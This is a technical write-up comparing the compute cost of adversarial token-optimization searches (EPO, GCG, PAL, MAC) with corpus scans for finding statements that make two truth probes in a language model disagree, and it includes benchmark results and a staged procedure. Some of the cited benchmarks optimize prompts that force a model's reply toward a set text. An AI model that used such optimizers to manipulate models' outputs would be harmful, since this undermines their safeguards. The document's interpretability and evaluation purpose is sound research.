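Nearly all the computing time in a token search goes to running the model on candidate statements, so the compute required depends mainly on the number of candidates, their length and the size of the model. A corpus scan runs the model on existing sentences instead, and its compute can be calculated the same way. For one pair of probes, a single search run takes far less compute than a large scan. The scan takes less if the search needs many runs or if there are many probes to compare.

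### The cost of one run

Suppose a search keeps M texts of n tokens each, makes r altered copies of each text at every iteration, and runs for T iterations. It tests T × M × r candidates, which contain T × M × r × n tokens. For EPO, Thompson and colleagues used 8 texts of 12 tokens, 32 copies of each text and 300 iterations. That makes 76,800 candidates, or 921,600 tokens.

A model with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives this estimate, plus a term for attention (the step that passes information between positions) that grows with the length of the text. For a 12-token statement in Llama-3.1-8B, attention adds about 0.02%.

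The gradient costs extra. During training, a backward pass takes about 4N operations per token. Half of these compute gradients for the weights, as the online guide How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains. A text search doesn't change the weights, so its backward pass needs only 2N, plus 2N for the forward pass before it. Each of the M texts needs one such pair of passes per iteration, which brings the total for a run to

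2N · n · T · M · (r + 2)

For EPO on Pythia-12B, this comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, about 6% of which are for gradients. GCG tests 512 candidates per gradient, so gradients account for only 0.4% of its operations.

By the same estimate, Thompson and colleagues' scan of 100 million tokens took 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, enough for 102 EPO runs. A scan of that size covers 8.3 million 12-token statements, over 100 times as many as one EPO run tests.

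### What changes the cost

This table applies EPO's settings to Llama-3.1-8B and then changes one thing at a time:

| Run | Operations |
|---|---|
| EPO's settings, 12-token statements | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Stopping at layer 16 of 32 | 0.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 24-token statements | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| GCG's original settings | 4.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama-3.1-70B instead of 8B | 13.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Scan of 100 million tokens | 160 × 10¹⁶ |

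If both probes read layer 16, the program can skip the upper half of the model. Adding a fluency penalty means running the whole model, because its next-token predictions come from the top layer. If a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, scores fluency instead, a search on probes for the 8B model would take about nine times as much compute.

The program can skip the rest of the pass for some candidates without changing which one wins. The penalty can only lower a candidate's score, so the disagreement objective D is an upper limit on the penalized score. The program computes D for the whole batch with the half-length pass, then finishes the pass for one candidate at a time, starting with the highest D. It stops once the next candidate's D is below the best penalized score so far. This works best if the penalty has a threshold, because fluent text then keeps its full D and quickly rules out most of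 the batch.

Longer statements can take more compute than the table suggests. Doubling the length doubles both the compute per candidate and the number of possible swaps, so testing the same share of swaps would take four times as much compute. Swapping a token doesn't affect the positions before it, though, so the program can reuse stored results for those positions. In a 12-token statement, this avoids reprocessing 46% of the tokens on average.

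The number of runs usually affects total compute more than any of these details. EPO's 300 iterations already include its restarts, but its results vary so much that one run is rarely enough. Thompson and colleagues ran it 60 times on a single neuron, which took 59% as much compute as their 100-million-token scan.

### Reported running times

One EPO run took about 200 seconds on a single RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, which works out to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, the 100-million-token scan would take 5.7 hours.

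Operation counts don't always predict running time. In Cardoso and colleagues' comparison of optimizers, each run took about 80 seconds on one A40, a GPU of similar speed. Their GCG runs on Gemma 2 2B needed only about a sixtieth of the operations of an EPO run on Pythia-12B but took 40% as long. Most of that time was probably spent on overhead rather than the model's arithmetic.

How long a search takes depends partly on the software. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GCG for 500 steps on Gemma-3-12B with two implementations and the same settings. Their own took about 60 minutes on an RTX A6000, while nanoGCG, a popular alternative, took 149 minutes and reached similar results. nanoGCG was slower partly because it repeatedly cleared the GPU's memory cache.

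Even the faster version took 18 times as long as EPO. It tested over three times as many candidates, each of which was roughly 50 tokens long including the surrounding prompt and target response.

A more complicated objective takes even more compute. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for an instruction that would make Qwen2.5-7B predict a set of number sequences as accurately as possible. GCG had to test every candidate instruction on four examples, and a run took 4.0 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. A search on truth probes would need more compute for the same reason if it averaged the disagreement over several paraphrases or surrounding prompts. Probes trained on pairs, as in CCS, double the compute.

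### Comparing many probes

A scan has a large advantage over a search because its results can be reused. Thompson et al. and Cardoso et al. both point out that the work of a scan can be spread over thousands of features, while a search has to start again for each one.

For truth probes, the researcher can save the activation at the end of every statement. With 8.3 million statements, 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, one layer takes up 68 gigabytes. Scoring a new linear probe on all the saved activations takes about 7 × 10¹⁰ operations, fewer than the model uses to process five tokens. A probe at an unsaved layer would require another scan.

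With K probes there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs a search in both orders, so the total is K(K − 1) searches. The table gives their cost as a multiple of one 100-million-token scan, using EPO's settings:

| Probes | Searches | Cost with 1 run per search | Cost with 10 runs per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
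| 11 | 110 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 20 | 380 | 3.7 | 37 |

Scanning the corpus takes less compute than searching once there are 11 probes, if each search is run once, or four probes, if each is run 10 times. For a single pair of probes, the two methods break even at 51 runs in each order. Model size doesn't change these figures because it affects both methods equally.

A fluency penalty increases the search's compute relative to the scan's, because the search has to run the whole model, while a scan of existing text needs no penalty and can stop at the probes' layer. If the probes are halfway up the model, the scan takes half as much compute. With one run per search, scanning then takes less compute than searching once there are eight probes, instead of 11.

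A researcher usually doesn't need to search every pair. If the labels for one pair rule out one of its probes, the researcher can drop that probe from the remaining comparisons. Finding the best of 20 probes then takes 38 searches, two for each of 19 pairs, instead of 380. Each statement also divides all 20 probes into those that label it true and those that label it false, so a few labels may eliminate several probes at once.

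The table compares only cost. EPO produced better results than the scan for some recognizable features, but not for random directions when its text had to be natural.

### Which optimizer to run

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimizers under the same compute limit of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per run. Each optimizer searched for 20 tokens that would make a language model begin its reply with a specified text. They ran each optimizer 45 times on each of four models and ranked it by how close it came to the target.

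Two variants of GCG, PAL and MAC, ranked highest, with average ranks of about 3 and 3.5, compared with 4.5 for GCG itself. Only PAL's lead over GCG was statistically significant. PAL also ranked first at three smaller budgets, down to 10¹⁶ operations. It changes how GCG samples candidates and tests 128 per step instead of 512. MAC combines each gradient with those from earlier steps. The continuous methods, GBDA and PEZ, ranked below most of the others.

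Surprisingly, RAL, a version of PAL that uses random numbers in place of the gradient, had an average rank of about 5, not significantly different from GCG's. PAL ranked significantly higher than RAL, which suggests that gradients help. But the two also test different numbers of candidates per step (128 for PAL and 32 for RAL), so the gradient may not explain the whole gap.

Computing gradients also takes little compute, about 1.5% of PAL's operations. The main reasons to avoid them are to save memory and to allow objectives that have no gradient, such as a language model's assessment of whether a stranger could judge the statement.

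Making a model produce a set text is quite different from moving two probe scores apart, but a second benchmark by Ben-Tov and Sharif is closer. They optimized text at the end of a passage so that the passage's embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text, would point in a chosen direction. PAL, MAC and GCG again ranked in the top three, and the full ranking was very similar to the first (rank correlation 0.94). However, the target was a single direction, not the difference between two highly correlated scores.

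Results on other tasks are less consistent. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) tested 33 methods on making five models output ten random tokens, with a limit of 10¹⁷ operations. GCG had an average loss of 4.43 (lower is better), and PGD, a continuous method, had 4.44. The methods that used no gradients had losses between 10.5 and 15.7, although RAL wasn't among them. An exact string of random tokens is a much narrower target than disagreement between two probes, so random swaps may work better on probes than these scores suggest.

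Tuning GCG's settings helped about as much as choosing a better variant. An automatic search over the settings lowered its loss to 3.26, and the best untuned variant reached 3.23. Methods written by an AI agent, Claude, reached losses as low as 1.85. A researcher could ask a similar agent to adapt an optimizer to the disagreement objective, since the score is easy to check automatically.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment with number sequences, the continuous methods GBDA and PGD reached lower losses than GCG (0.452 and 0.461, against 0.470) and took less time, but all three produced gibberish. Their own method, SALVE, had the lowest loss, 0.437, and was the fastest, at 1.5 hours. SALVE optimizes a soft prompt and then asks the model to repeat it in words. This makes sense for an instruction, but it may not work for a statement that has to make two probes disagree.

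Because results depend so much on the task, it makes sense to first try PAL, RAL and plain GCG on the actual probes, giving each the same small budget on the same ten statements. If RAL does as well as PAL, the gradient isn't helping on this pair of probes.

### A staged procedure

The cheapest approach is to begin with existing text and pay for a search only if the text doesn't settle the question:

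1. Use simple text rules to collect stand-alone statements from a corpus.
2. Run the model on about 80,000 of them, which costs as much as one EPO run. Save the activations and estimate the correlation between the probes.
3. Read the statements with the strongest disagreements in each order. If they share an obvious pattern, write more statements of that kind and have them labeled.
4. If there are too few strong disagreements, decide between a larger scan and a search.
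5. Start the search from the best natural statements, in both orders and on several topics.
6. Group the results by the feature that divides the probes, and stop when new runs keep finding the same features.
7. Check the results and have people label those that pass.

As a rough guide for step 4, the Gaussian baseline predicts about one strong disagreement among 8.3 million statements if the probes have a correlation of 0.9, and almost certainly none at 0.95. But if the probes disagree on some unusual kind of sentence that makes up one in 10,000, the scan would find about 800 examples. The main reason to run a larger scan is therefore the chance that the corpus contains such sentences.

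Golan and colleagues also moved from selecting natural sentences to editing them, because selection covers only a small part of the possible sentences. For truth probes, starting from the best results of a scan should shorten the search, since the probes already disagree on those statements. A few searches should still start from ordinary statements, because otherwise they may only produce stronger versions of the disagreements the scan already found.

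The Good–Turing estimate can help decide when to stop searching. The chance that the next run will find a new kind of disagreement is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. Suppose 20 runs found 13 statements that depend on negation, six that depend on reported speech and one that depends on a unit of measurement. The estimate is 1/20, or 5%, so another run of the same sort is unlikely to find a new kind. If five kinds had appeared only once, the estimate would be 25%, and continuing would make sense. The estimate covers only the kinds of disagreement that this optimizer can reach from these starting points.

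Whether the compute is worth buying depends on the price of a trusted label. If a GPU costs $1 an hour, an EPO run on a 12-billion-parameter model costs about 6 cents, and 40 runs cost $2.22. If one result in five passes the checks, those runs yield eight usable statements.

Suppose the two probes assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the best natural statements, and 0.9 and 0.1 to the statements the search finds. Choosing between the probes then takes about 60 labels with natural statements and about four with optimized ones, provided the probabilities are still accurate on optimized text. The search saves 56 labels, so it pays for itself if a label costs more than 4 cents. On a model 100 times as large, the same search would cost $222, and the break-even price would be about $4 per label. At that price, the search would be worth running for claims that an expert needs an hour to verify,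 but not for facts anyone can look up.
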